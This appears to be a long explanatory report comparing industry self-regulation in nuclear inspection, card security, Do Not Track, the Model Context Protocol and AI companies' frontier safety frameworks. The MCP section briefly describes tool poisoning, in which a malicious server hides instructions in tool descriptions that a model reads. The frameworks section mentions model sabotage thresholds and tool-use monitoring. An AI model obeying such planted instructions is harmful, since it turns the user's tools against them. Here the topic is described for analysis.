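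Trade secrets may be a bigger obstacle than competition itself. In 2010, Michael Bromwich, head of the US offshore drilling regulator, warned that oil companies might resist inspections that revealed confidential technology to competitors. Nuclear plants used a few well-known designs, so visiting inspectors had less to copy.

King and Lenox emphasize the role of the regulator most, which Rees described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Peach Bottom case supports their view, but the NRC was not strict everywhere. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that 76 high-priority safety improvements were still missing across at least 62 nuclear plants. The NRC had officially resolved some of the underlying problems as early as 1978.

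INPO needs a regulator that can close a plant and will listen when INPO reports a problem, but the regulator doesn't have to catch everything itself. Chemical companies had regulators too, but their association did not inspect its members, so it had no findings of its own to pass on.

The regulator's role is the most convincing of the three explanations because it also helps explain the mixed results within Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the code worked better where existing law and liability already made improvement worthwhile. But INPO's link to insurance gave operators another reason to comply, and two industries are too few to separate the effects.

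The two organisations also had different jobs. The Chemical Manufacturers Association began by protecting its members from harmful regulation, and it continued to defend them while it ran Responsible Care. INPO does not campaign or lobby for nuclear power. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought this separation so important that it wanted any similar body for oil companies to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, whose drilling standards it had criticised as weak.

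### Criticism of INPO's secrecy

The American nuclear industry became much safer after INPO's creation. By 2010 it had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the Deepwater Horizon commission reported that collective radiation accident rates had fallen sixfold since the 1980s. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every operator belonged to it, so researchers had no non-members to compare them with, and operators also gained experience and faced closer government attention.

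INPO's confidentiality makes its work even harder to judge. It does not publish its grades. Its members must not share its reports with outsiders and are supposed to keep its documents out of lawsuits. When INPO shares a lesson from one plant with the others, it removes the plant's name. Claims Journal credits INPO's success partly to reviews that are harsh and private. Employees may well speak more freely if their answers won't be reported in the press or used in court.

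But people who live beside a plant cannot find out whether its grade is a 1 or a 4. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little rigour, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. If 80 to 90 percent of plants receive one of the top two grades, the plants may be good or the inspectors may be generous, and outsiders cannot tell which.

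The NRC provides a partial check. Its staff can watch some of INPO's inspections if the utility agrees, and the two organisations share certain data. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the owner has not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. This duty does not cover a plant that obeys the law but falls short of INPO's higher standards. The chemical industry's critics had better evidence, because federal law required chemical plants to report their emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care.

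## Card security and Do Not Track: one code with penalties, one without

A jointly owned insurer and a federal regulator backed INPO's inspectors. Companies can sometimes enforce a code without either if they control something that everyone else in the market needs. Visa, MasterCard and their rivals run the networks that carry card payments, so they could write a data security code and make it a condition of taking their cards. The groups that worked on Do Not Track, a browser setting that lets users ask websites not to track them, had no similar power over websites, and few websites honoured it.

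### How the card networks came to share a standard

In 1999 Visa announced a security programme for businesses that took card payments online. MasterCard, American Express and Discover soon set up their own. Shops that accepted several brands had to follow several programmes, and many struggled to comply, according to the payment company Worldpay.

The card networks competed for customers but had little reason to compete over security checklists. A theft at one shop could expose cards of every brand it accepted, and no network was likely to earn more because its password rules differed from Visa's. In terms of the format game from the first section, the extra gain from having one's own design chosen, *D*, was probably close to zero.

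The common standard, called the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), appeared in 2004. According to Verizon's *The History of PCI Compliance*, Visa developed the first version itself and worked with MasterCard and others on later ones. But Visa's *Security Standards* says that Visa and MasterCard developed it together from the start. PCI DSS has 12 basic requirements, such as installing a firewall and replacing the default passwords on new equipment.

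In September 2006 Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and the Japanese network JCB founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard. The council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006) promised common audit procedures and a single list of approved assessors. Merchants and banks could comment on drafts and elect a board of advisers, but the five networks owned the council. The council wrote the rules, but each network still enforced them through its own compliance programme.

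### Enforcement by contract

A shop usually has a contract with a bank that processes its card payments, and the bank has a contract with the card network. If the shop breaks the security rules, the network can fine the bank, which can then recover the money from the shop. This gives the bank its own reason to make sure the shop complies.

Representative Yvette Clarke described the checks at a March 2009 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010). Every business that stores, processes or transmits card data must certify its compliance once a year. Smaller businesses can assess themselves, but larger ones need an approved outside assessor. The networks can fine a business that doesn't comply or stop it from taking their cards.

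Few retailers could survive without card payments, so exclusion is a severe threat. But a network that excludes a large retailer also loses the fees on that retailer's sales, so a fine is presumably the more believable penalty.

Clarke estimated that compliance cost the largest merchants up to $18 million a year. The networks changed the standard only by unanimous consent. In the first section's invented industry, unanimity produced a weak rule because the least willing firm had to pay for whatever passed. Here merchants paid most of the cost but had no vote, so the networks had less reason to keep the requirements cheap.

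### Compliance between assessments

In February 2008 the grocery chain Hannaford learned that thieves were using card numbers stolen from its network. The next day, it received its certificate of compliance with the card security rules. Hackers had installed software on servers at all its stores to copy data as customers paid. ATM Marketplace reported that Heartland, a payment processor, had also complied with the rules before its own breach.

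Bob Russo, who ran the council, told the hearing that the council had never found a breached company fully compliant at the time of the breach. He explained that a company could pass its assessment and fall out of compliance almost immediately.

Verizon, whose staff carry out assessments, has measured how often this happens by checking companies between their annual assessments. Digital Transactions and eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) report the early results. Information Security Buzz's *Payment Security Compliance Drops For The First Time In Six Years* (2018), Verizon's *Payment security compliance declines* and Security Management's *Payment Problems* report the later ones.

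| Year | Companies that met every requirement |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.5% |
| 2013 | 11.1% |
| 2014 | 20% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.5% |
| 2018 | 36.7% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |

These figures cover companies that Verizon assessed, which may not be typical. They also make security look worse than it was, because a company fails if it misses one requirement. If companies met each of the 12 requirements 90 percent of the time, and the lapses were unrelated, only 28 percent would meet all 12. Still, compliance halved in three years even though the penalties remained. Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* attributes this to a lack of long-term strategy and commitment among business leaders.

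The low rates also weaken Russo's defence of the standard. Verizon's *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* repeats the claim that no breached company was fully compliant. But if 20 percent of companies comply at any moment, and compliance has no effect on breaches, there is an 11 percent chance that ten breached companies will all be non-compliant. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for a larger number of breaches. Even then, investigators search a breached company harder than an annual assessor does, so they are more likely to find a lapse.

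A company might let its security precautions slip between assessments to save money. Suppose a shop pays $1,000 a month to keep them up, and its assessor visits in one month of the year. Dropping them for the other 11 months saves $11,000. If that raises the chance of a breach by 2 percentage points, the shop saves money on average unless a breach would cost it more than $550,000 in fines and other losses. A manager who thinks a breach is unlikely may do only what is needed to pass the assessment.

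Representative Bennie Thompson, who chaired the full committee, thought the standard encouraged this by letting companies "check boxes" without being secure. Clarke wanted companies to attack their own systems regularly to find weaknesses. Verizon's figures suggest companies were neglecting such work. Between 2013 and 2014, compliance improved for 11 of the 12 requirements but fell from 40 to 33 percent for the requirement to test security systems.

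### Who should have paid for card security?

Retailers also thought the networks were making them pay for a weakness in the cards. American cards then stored their data on a magnetic stripe, which a thief could copy. Retail IT Insights' *NRF Calls PCI Standards 'Elaborate Patch'* reports that David Hogan of the National Retail Federation called the standard an "elaborate patch". He wanted retailers to be free not to keep card numbers. CU Times' *Card Industry Security Standards Draw Heat From Congress* (2009) quotes Michael Jones, chief information officer of the craft chain Michaels, complaining that the rules were expensive, confusing and "ultimately subjective".

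Clarke pointed to Britain, where banks had introduced cards with a chip and a PIN. Losses on the transactions these cards protected fell from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. But counterfeit fraud against British customers rose by 46 percent between 2006 and 2007, because criminals used copied cards in countries without the technology.

That comparison supports the retailers' complaint about who was paying. The networks and banks could demand better security from shops at little cost to themselves, but they would have had to spend their own money on new cards. The comparison doesn't show that chips would have made PCI DSS unnecessary, since thieves can also use stolen numbers online. It is hard to tell how many thefts PCI DSS prevented, because it applies to every business that handles card data, leaving no comparison group.

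### What did "Do Not Track" mean?

Do Not Track began with a 2007 proposal by privacy groups for a list like America's Do Not Call register of people telemarketers should not phone. In the simpler version that spread, a browser with the setting turned on adds "DNT: 1" to every request it sends for a web page. In December 2010, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, supported the general idea. PPC Land's *Explaining DNT* records that Internet Explorer and Firefox added the signal in March 2011, and that Safari and Chrome had followed by the end of 2012.

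Each website decides how to respond to the signal, which doesn't block anything itself, so browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates needed to agree on what a website should do. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) set up a working group to write the rules. Tene and Hughes (2014) interviewed people involved in the process for *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*. At the workshop that led to the group, participants had hummed for the definition of "tracking" they preferred, and the hums were fairly evenly divided.

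MediaPost reported that nearly everyone agreed that people who turned on the signal should not see advertisements chosen from their browsing history. But advertisers wanted to keep collecting some of that history for purposes such as market research, and privacy advocates wanted the collection to stop. The two sides also disagreed about whether scrambling a user's identifier made the data anonymous. Yahoo's Shane Wiley argued that scrambling was enough to separate the data from a real person, while the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and Stanford's Jonathan Mayer objected that someone might be able to reverse it.

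Do Not Track was easy to support in general because "track" was undefined. At the White House in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of trade groups, committed to honouring browser settings about data collection (Digital Advertising Alliance, 2012). Advertisers could take this as a promise about which advertisements people saw, while privacy advocates could hope it would end the collection. Neither side had to give anything up until they tried to work out the details.

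A W3C draft from February 2013 avoided the word "tracking" and listed three rival definitions of a "first party", roughly the site a person means to visit. That July, CNNMoney (2013) counted 25 major unresolved disagreements, including the definition of tracking. As with "reasonable" patent licences, the parties had agreed on a word but not on its meaning. But a court could interpret a patent owner's promise, whereas a website that received the Do Not Track signal had usually made no promise.

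### Microsoft's default and the advertisers' withdrawal

On 31 May 2012, Microsoft announced that its next browser, Internet Explorer 10, would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Internet Explorer had more than half of the desktop browser market. Advertisers had been willing to negotiate because they expected most people to leave their settings alone. If 10 percent of users change the setting, advertisers lose data on 10 percent of users when the signal is off by default and 90 percent when it is on.

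The same day, the alliance objected that Microsoft had acted without consulting the industry's self-regulatory programme. In September Roy Fielding, who helped write the Do Not Track standard, wrote a patch that made the widely used Apache web server software ignore Internet Explorer 10's signal. He argued that the signal protected nobody unless websites believed a real person had chosen it, according to IAPP's *Web Software To Ignore DNT by Default Setting* (2012). In October, according to Next TV's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track*, the alliance announced that its members need not honour automatic signals and that the bodies enforcing its code would not punish members for ignoring them.

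Everyone Tene and Hughes interviewed saw Microsoft's decision as a turning point. One participant thought Microsoft wanted an advantage over Google. In the DVD talks, IBM had used its weight as a customer to make a merged design more attractive than continuing to fight. Microsoft's move instead gave advertisers more to lose by agreeing, and they were free to refuse. But Mayer noted that outside pressure could also produce concessions. Privacy advocates softened their position when Microsoft's decision threatened the talks, and advertisers hinted at compromise when browser makers seemed ready to block tracking themselves.

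Most of the time, advertisers had little reason to hurry. They could keep collecting data while the group argued, and Tene and Hughes conclude that they lost nothing by stalling because no law would follow if the talks failed. In the war of attrition described earlier, reducing the losses from waiting to a tenth makes the expected delay ten times as long. The actual talks were also uneven, since privacy advocates had to spend time and travel to take part, which Mayer gave as a reason for resigning.

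Arvind Narayanan, who helped design the Do Not Track signal, thought advertisers had joined the talks because they feared a federal law. In a statement quoted in Stanford CIS's *How the tragic death of Do Not Track ruined the web*, he argued that when no law came, the long negotiations helped the industry by creating "the illusion of a voluntary self-regulatory process".

In July 2013 the working group rejected the advertisers' proposal. According to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), the proposal would have limited how companies stored the addresses of pages a person visited but let them keep recording presumed interests, such as travel. The alliance withdrew on 17 September. In the withdrawal letter, its director, Mastria (2013), complained that the group had not defined "tracking" or the harm it meant to prevent, and accused a co-chair of abandoning the W3C's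 procedures. The following June, the alliance asked the W3C to end the project (Associations Now, 2014).

Microsoft eventually stopped turning on the Do Not Track signal by default, because the draft standard now required the user to make a deliberate choice and websites could have used the default as an excuse to ignore the signal (Microsoft 2015). The advertisers had left the negotiations a year and a half earlier.

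### A standard that required nothing

The group finally defined tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across separate contexts and using, keeping or sharing it outside the context where it arose. But W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) only describes the signal and sets no rules for how a website must treat a person who sends it. Those rules are in a companion document, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), and websites could choose whether to adopt them.

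Even a website that adopted the companion document could disregard the signal if it told the browser and explained why in its privacy policy. A site could also keep using the data it collected from its own visitors. Outside companies such as advertising networks faced limits, with exceptions for billing, security, debugging and counting how often someone had seen an advertisement. MIT Technology Review's *Ad Men and Browser Geeks Collide over Web Protocols* noted that small advertising networks and publishers therefore had more to fear than the largest web companies, which people visit directly.

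A public promise to comply could also be risky, because the FTC can act against a company that breaks its published commitments. A company that promised nothing avoided that risk, since the FTC had no rule requiring websites to honour Do Not Track.

The W3C had already seen a privacy standard fail this way. Only one major browser, Internet Explorer, supported P3P, a 2002 format for browser-readable privacy policies. Thousands of websites posted false policies to get past the browser's cookie blocking.

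The working group closed in January 2019 because too few websites and browsers had adopted its specifications or planned to. The University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) names Facebook and Twitter among the companies that ignored the signal. It also notes that so few people used the setting that websites could combine it with other browser details to identify those who did.

### Blocking by browsers and a signal with legal force

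Browser makers could protect their users without the advertisers' agreement. Much tracking relies on third-party cookies, small files that let an outside company recognise the same browser on many sites. Mozilla announced in February 2013 that Firefox would block them, but Firefox did not block known tracking cookies by default until 2019. Safari began blocking all third-party cookies in 2020. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, abandoned a long-delayed plan to remove them from Chrome.

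Blocking works even if the website objects, but websites can look for ways around it. Tene and Hughes write that by the time European lawmakers passed rules on cookies, companies were already moving to tracking on their own servers and to identifiers built into devices.

In 2020, browser makers, publishers and privacy groups revived Do Not Track's approach with Global Privacy Control. It is also a short signal that a browser sends with each request, but California's privacy law treats it as an instruction not to sell or share the person's data. IDESG's *Do Not Track* records that businesses were told in a July 2021 update to support the signal immediately. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. A California law passed in 2025 requires browsers to offer such a setting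 from 2027.

California's rule is narrower than privacy advocates wanted Do Not Track to be, because a business can still collect data for its own use. But the law defines selling and sharing, so advertisers cannot avoid complying by disputing what the signal means.

### Who paid and who could punish

| | PCI DSS | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the cost | Merchants and payment processors | Mainly advertising networks and publishers | Businesses that sell or share personal data |
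| Who could punish | Card networks, through banks | The FTC, if a company broke its own promise | State authorities |
| Did the enforcer gain from compliance? | Yes, through less fraud and more trust in cards | Not financially | Not financially |

The card networks had the power to punish businesses and a commercial reason to use it, since they gain when shops prevent fraud. This helps explain why businesses kept submitting to assessments they disliked. But that commercial interest has limits, because the networks also gain when shops bear the blame and expense of fraud that better cards would have prevented. California's authorities don't profit from compliance, so their enforcement depends more on their budgets and on political support.

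The two codes differed in more than penalties. Protecting card data costs a shop money but also helps it avoid theft, whereas honouring Do Not Track would have reduced the value of the advertisements that paid for many websites. The W3C also needed the agreement of the companies that would lose that income, while the card networks could impose PCI DSS on merchants. Browser makers might have created some of the same pressure by blocking the cookies of companies that ignored the signal, but in 2012 and 2013 they were still deciding how much tracking to block.

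## The Model Context Protocol: AI companies share a connection standard

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a set of rules for connecting AI models to outside software and data, such as a payment service or a company's files. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Within six months, Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had agreed to support it. Supporting MCP makes an AI company's product more useful, whereas websites lost money by obeying Do Not Track.

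A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text and needs other software to open a file or send an email. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that developers used to write a separate connector for every new source of data. Connecting 5 AI applications to 200 services this way would take 1,000 connectors. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each application and service adds support for it once, for a total of 205 implementations.

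### How a request travels from model to tool and back

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) distinguishes three pieces of software. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chatbot. The client is the part of the host that manages a connection. The server is a program that gives access to a service, mainly by offering tools, which are actions the model can request.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to find last year's budget in their company's files.

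1. The host asks the file server what tools it has. The server lists one called "search_files", with a description and the inputs it accepts.
2. The host gives the description to the model along with the person's question. The model responds with a request to search for "budget".
3. The host asks the person for permission, and the client sends the server a message whose core looks like this:

```
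{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_files", "arguments": {"query": "budget"}}}
```

4. The server searches the files and sends back the results with the same number, 7, so that the client can match them to its request.
5. The host adds the results to the text the model is working from. The model then writes an answer or requests another tool.

The model never contacts the file store directly, so the server can run a search without identifying whether the request came from Claude, ChatGPT or Google's Gemini.

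### From Anthropic's project to a shared foundation

The first working version ran in Claude's desktop app. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024) describes how the app started each server as a separate program on the user's computer. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, and the payments company Block was an early user.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced support for MCP on 26 March 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). Google followed in April. The Star's *GitHub, Microsoft join Anthropic's MCP steering committee* (2025) reported that Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub joined the committee on 19 May.

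In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with Block and OpenAI. The foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software. Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft among its top-tier members. By February 2026, the foundation had 146 members, including Huawei, and an Amazon executive chaired its board, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2026).

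Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) said that the project's existing maintainers would keep running it as before after the transfer. David Soria Parra, who created MCP at Anthropic with Justin Spahr-Summers, was still a lead maintainer in November 2026. But Anthropic's rivals also have a say. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* lists OpenAI's Nick Cooper as both a board member and a core maintainer of the protocol. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) counts more than 2,500 contributors.

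Monthly downloads of MCP's software kits rose from about 97 million in late 2025 to more than 700 million a year later, according to Anthropic's figures. Faisal's *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (2026) reports the later figure. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems may fetch the same package repeatedly. Tool calls are a more direct measure, and ChatGPT users made 98 times as many through MCP in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

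A few servers account for much of MCP's use. On 5 December 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *Which MCP servers are actually installed?* listed 78,140 servers and measured installations for 24,806 of them. Ten servers accounted for 65 percent of the measured installations.

### Why rivals adopted a competitor's design

In the format game from the first section, a rival could adopt MCP and receive *C*, the gain from sharing a format. Or it could launch its own protocol, which would add *D* to that gain if everyone else switched, but leave it with only *B* if they didn't. If the rival thinks the others will switch with probability *q*, launching is worth *q*(*C* + *D*) + (1 − *q*)*B*. This is more than *C* only if

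*q* > (*C* − *B*)/(*C* − *B* + *D*).

If *C* is 10 and *B* is 3, the required confidence depends on the prize for winning.

| Extra gain from owning the winning format (*D*) | Confidence needed to launch a rival format |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 21 | 25% |

MCP was probably close to the first row. Anthropic had released it as open source, so its rivals didn't owe royalties, and the companies compete mainly over their models. Meanwhile *C* kept growing, because every server built for Claude could also work with any other application that supported MCP. Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK* reports that when OpenAI adopted MCP, Altman explained simply that "people love MCP".

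Such statements are partly publicity, but the companies have also put work into the protocol. Google began offering its cloud services through MCP in December 2025. *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services* (Bachman and Berenberg, 2025) called the protocol "a common standard". Amazon contributed an extension for long-running jobs.

A firm that adopts a competitor's format risks the competitor later changing it to suit itself. The foundation reduced this risk, but OpenAI and Google had agreed to support MCP months before the foundation existed, so they can't have considered the risk very serious.

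MCP also spread quickly because Anthropic wrote and published a complete first version without a committee, so rivals had no draft to argue over and no reason to stall. The other companies gained influence only over later revisions, so the original design wasn't a compromise like the ATM cell or the DVD.

Google launched the closest thing to a competing protocol, Agent2Agent, in April 2025, the same month it backed MCP. Agent2Agent lets AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over several steps, find and work with one another. Google Cloud (2025) presented it as complementing MCP, and Microsoft supported both. The two could have become rivals, because a developer can also offer an agent to other agents as an MCP tool, but each company could sponsor one standard and still use the other. OpenAI contributed a convention, AGENTS.md, to the same foundation as MCP. Sponsoring a related standard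 gives a company some of the prestige of ownership without a format war.

### What the first version left out

A service that holds private data has to verify who is asking (authentication) and check what that person has allowed (authorization). Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) stated that neither was part of the core specification and left clients and servers to arrange their own. The first version did tell hosts to get a user's explicit consent before running any tool, but acknowledged that the protocol "cannot enforce" this.

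The omission was easier to justify when servers ran on the user's own computer and could use passwords or keys already stored there. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that the design suited a single application connecting to a local program but broke down when organisations began running servers online at scale. An online server has to keep many users' data separate.

The maintainers added protections in four revisions, from March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) to July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

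| Revision | Access and security | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | First authorization system; labels for tools that can destroy data | New method for connecting to online servers; requests can travel in batches |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want access | Batches removed again |
| November 2025 | Users can grant permissions in stages | Servers can supply icons for their tools |
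| July 2026 | Clients must check who issued an approval, if the issuer is named | Each request stands alone |

The authorization system uses OAuth, which many websites already use to let one program act for a user in another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a server refuses a client that asks for protected files without permission and directs it to an authorization server, which handles logins. The client identifies itself there and opens a browser page where the person can approve specific permissions, such as reading files. It then receives an access token, a digital key that it must attach to every request. Each token is for one server, and other servers must reject it. Otherwise, a malicious server could use a token it received to reach the person's data elsewhere.

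### What the installed base prevented

In the original design, a client and server exchanged setup information at the start of a session and kept it until the session ended. A service running on many machines therefore had to send all of a session's requests to the same machine or share session records among its machines. The July 2026 revision removed sessions and put the necessary information in each request, so any machine can answer it.

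This change was incompatible with existing software. Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged that the redesign "needed a clean break" and gave developers ten weeks to test it. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) described the work this created for advertising companies. So 20 months after the launch, the maintainers replaced one of MCP's most basic features despite a large installed base. Like the southern railways' cartel, they could set a date for the change, and they had updated the four main software kits by then.

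The maintainers have been more cautious in repairing authorization. Clients must now check that the name of the authorization server that approved a request matches the one they expected, which prevents an attacker's server from passing itself off as another. But if the server doesn't send its name and hasn't indicated that it will, the client skips the check. Rejecting such responses would cut off login systems that don't yet send the name, so the maintainers have left that for a future version. They also kept an old way for clients to register because some login systems support nothing newer, though they now advise against using it.

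Authorization as a whole is still optional. That makes sense for a program on someone's own computer, or for an online server that offers only public information. But even when an online server supports authorization, the specification only recommends that it follow the authorization rules in full.

One explanation for the difference is that abolishing sessions benefited operators directly by making their services cheaper to run. Model Context Protocol (2026) quotes several operators who welcomed the change for this reason. Stricter logins mostly protect users and create extra work for operators. But the maintainers also have less control over logins, because many authorization servers belong to companies outside the project, which don't have to follow its schedule.

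The maintainers have promised to avoid further sudden changes that break existing software. They must now wait at least twelve months after deprecating a feature before removing it. This gives companies time to adapt, but it can also keep an outdated login method in use for another year.

### Rules that software can ignore and still work

A server that uses the wrong message format for MCP will fail as soon as someone connects to it, but a server that doesn't check whether a token was meant for it will work normally until someone attacks it.

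WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, reported that developers still widely omitted two protections. Clients often failed to specify which server they were requesting access to, which had been compulsory since June 2025, and servers often failed to check that a token was meant for them. WorkOS profits when companies worry about such gaps, but one would expect developers to omit protections when doing so has no visible effect.

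Logins don't prevent tool poisoning, in which a malicious server hides instructions in the tool descriptions that a model reads. Asking the user for permission offers some protection, but frequent requests are tiresome, and AI companies want agents that need less attention. Faisal describes the features that Anthropic introduced for MCP's second anniversary as ways to let Claude work longer without a person watching.

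Some of the stricter rules come from companies that control access to users. CRN's *Microsoft Build 2025* (2025) reported that Microsoft would require signed code and security testing before it listed a server in Windows. Microsoft can insist on this because developers want access to its customers, which is much the same reason card networks can insist on PCI DSS. The protocol's maintainers have also begun to require a matching test before a change to the standard becomes final. These tests could expose missing security checks as well as faulty messages, but only if someone runs them on the software.

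MCP is a clear case of what Faveri and colleagues call technical interoperability. Companies adopted it quickly, but this is weak evidence of how they would treat a costly safeguard. OpenAI gained access to more tools as soon as it supported MCP. If it delayed a new model by a month for extra safety tests, it would lose a month of sales, and competitors could win customers in the meantime. MCP's security rules are a closer comparison, and the industry has left important protections in them optional, even though these cost far less than a month's delay.

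## How AI companies' safety frameworks came to resemble one another

AI companies have something close to a shared safety standard, although they never negotiated one. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for in its most advanced AI models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by the end of 2025. The frameworks share many parts, but each company writes its own, judges its own compliance, and can change the text when it chooses.

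### From threshold to safeguard

Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced that risk. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards even during development.

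OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI checks for this with evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers have to draw out the model's full ability, because a careless test can miss a dangerous ability. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees their decision.

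OpenAI's Astra model went through this process in 2026. In August, after early evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, and put its largest training run on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had also begun to monitor everything Astra did with tools. This monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for the release rather than cancelling it.

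### From White House promises to twelve frameworks

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The companies did not specify which test results would stop a release. The same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on the safety of advanced AI. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

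METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed in 2023 that companies tie particular safeguards to particular abilities. In September of that year, Anthropic adopted the idea in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Before an international summit at Bletchley Park in November, the UK government described much the same approach, in which companies set thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each one, and prepare to pause if the safeguards aren't ready.

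At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The commitments included no penalty for failing to publish a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, which leaves eight signatories without one. The Chinese company Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name of Zhipu, still had none in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

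| Company | First framework | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 2.0 in October 2024, 3.0 in February 2026, 3.4 in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2 in April 2025; rewrite announced in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025, 3.1 in April 2026 |

### What the frameworks have in common

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements.

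| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out full ability | 7 |

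These counts record only whether a company addressed a subject, and companies can use similar words while promising different things. For example, many frameworks have a threshold for help with biological weapons. The threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework covered models that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical education. OpenAI's covers "meaningful" help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's covers models that would help people with low to medium resources enough to increase the expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. None of these definitions gives a number. The companies have agreed on a term more than on its meaning, as the advertisers and privacy advocates did when they discussed "tracking".

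*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five frameworks with international standards for managing risk, such as ISO 31000. The frameworks had useful features that general standards rarely include, such as outside stress tests and channels for reporting serious incidents. But they often failed to define risk or explain their choice of thresholds. The standards judge a risk by the severity and likelihood of an outcome, whereas a capability threshold describes only what a model can do.

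To judge whether its safeguards are good enough, a company needs to estimate how many attempts to cause harm would succeed with and without them, and a finding that its model has crossed a threshold doesn't supply those estimates. Suppose, for example, that 200 people a year try to make a certain weapon, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that a model's help would raise that chance to 1 in 1,000. The expected number of successes would then rise from 0.02 a year to 0.2. If safeguards blocked the model's help 95 percent of the time, the number would fall to 0.029.

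AI companies' safety frameworks adapt faster than ISO standards. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic updated its framework from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months. But a company can also remove rules just as quickly.

The three companies with the oldest frameworks also differ in how they test models and who can stop a release.

| | Anthropic (version 3.0) | OpenAI (late 2026) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1) |
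|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a model, automated AI research | High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | Tracked and Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, among others |
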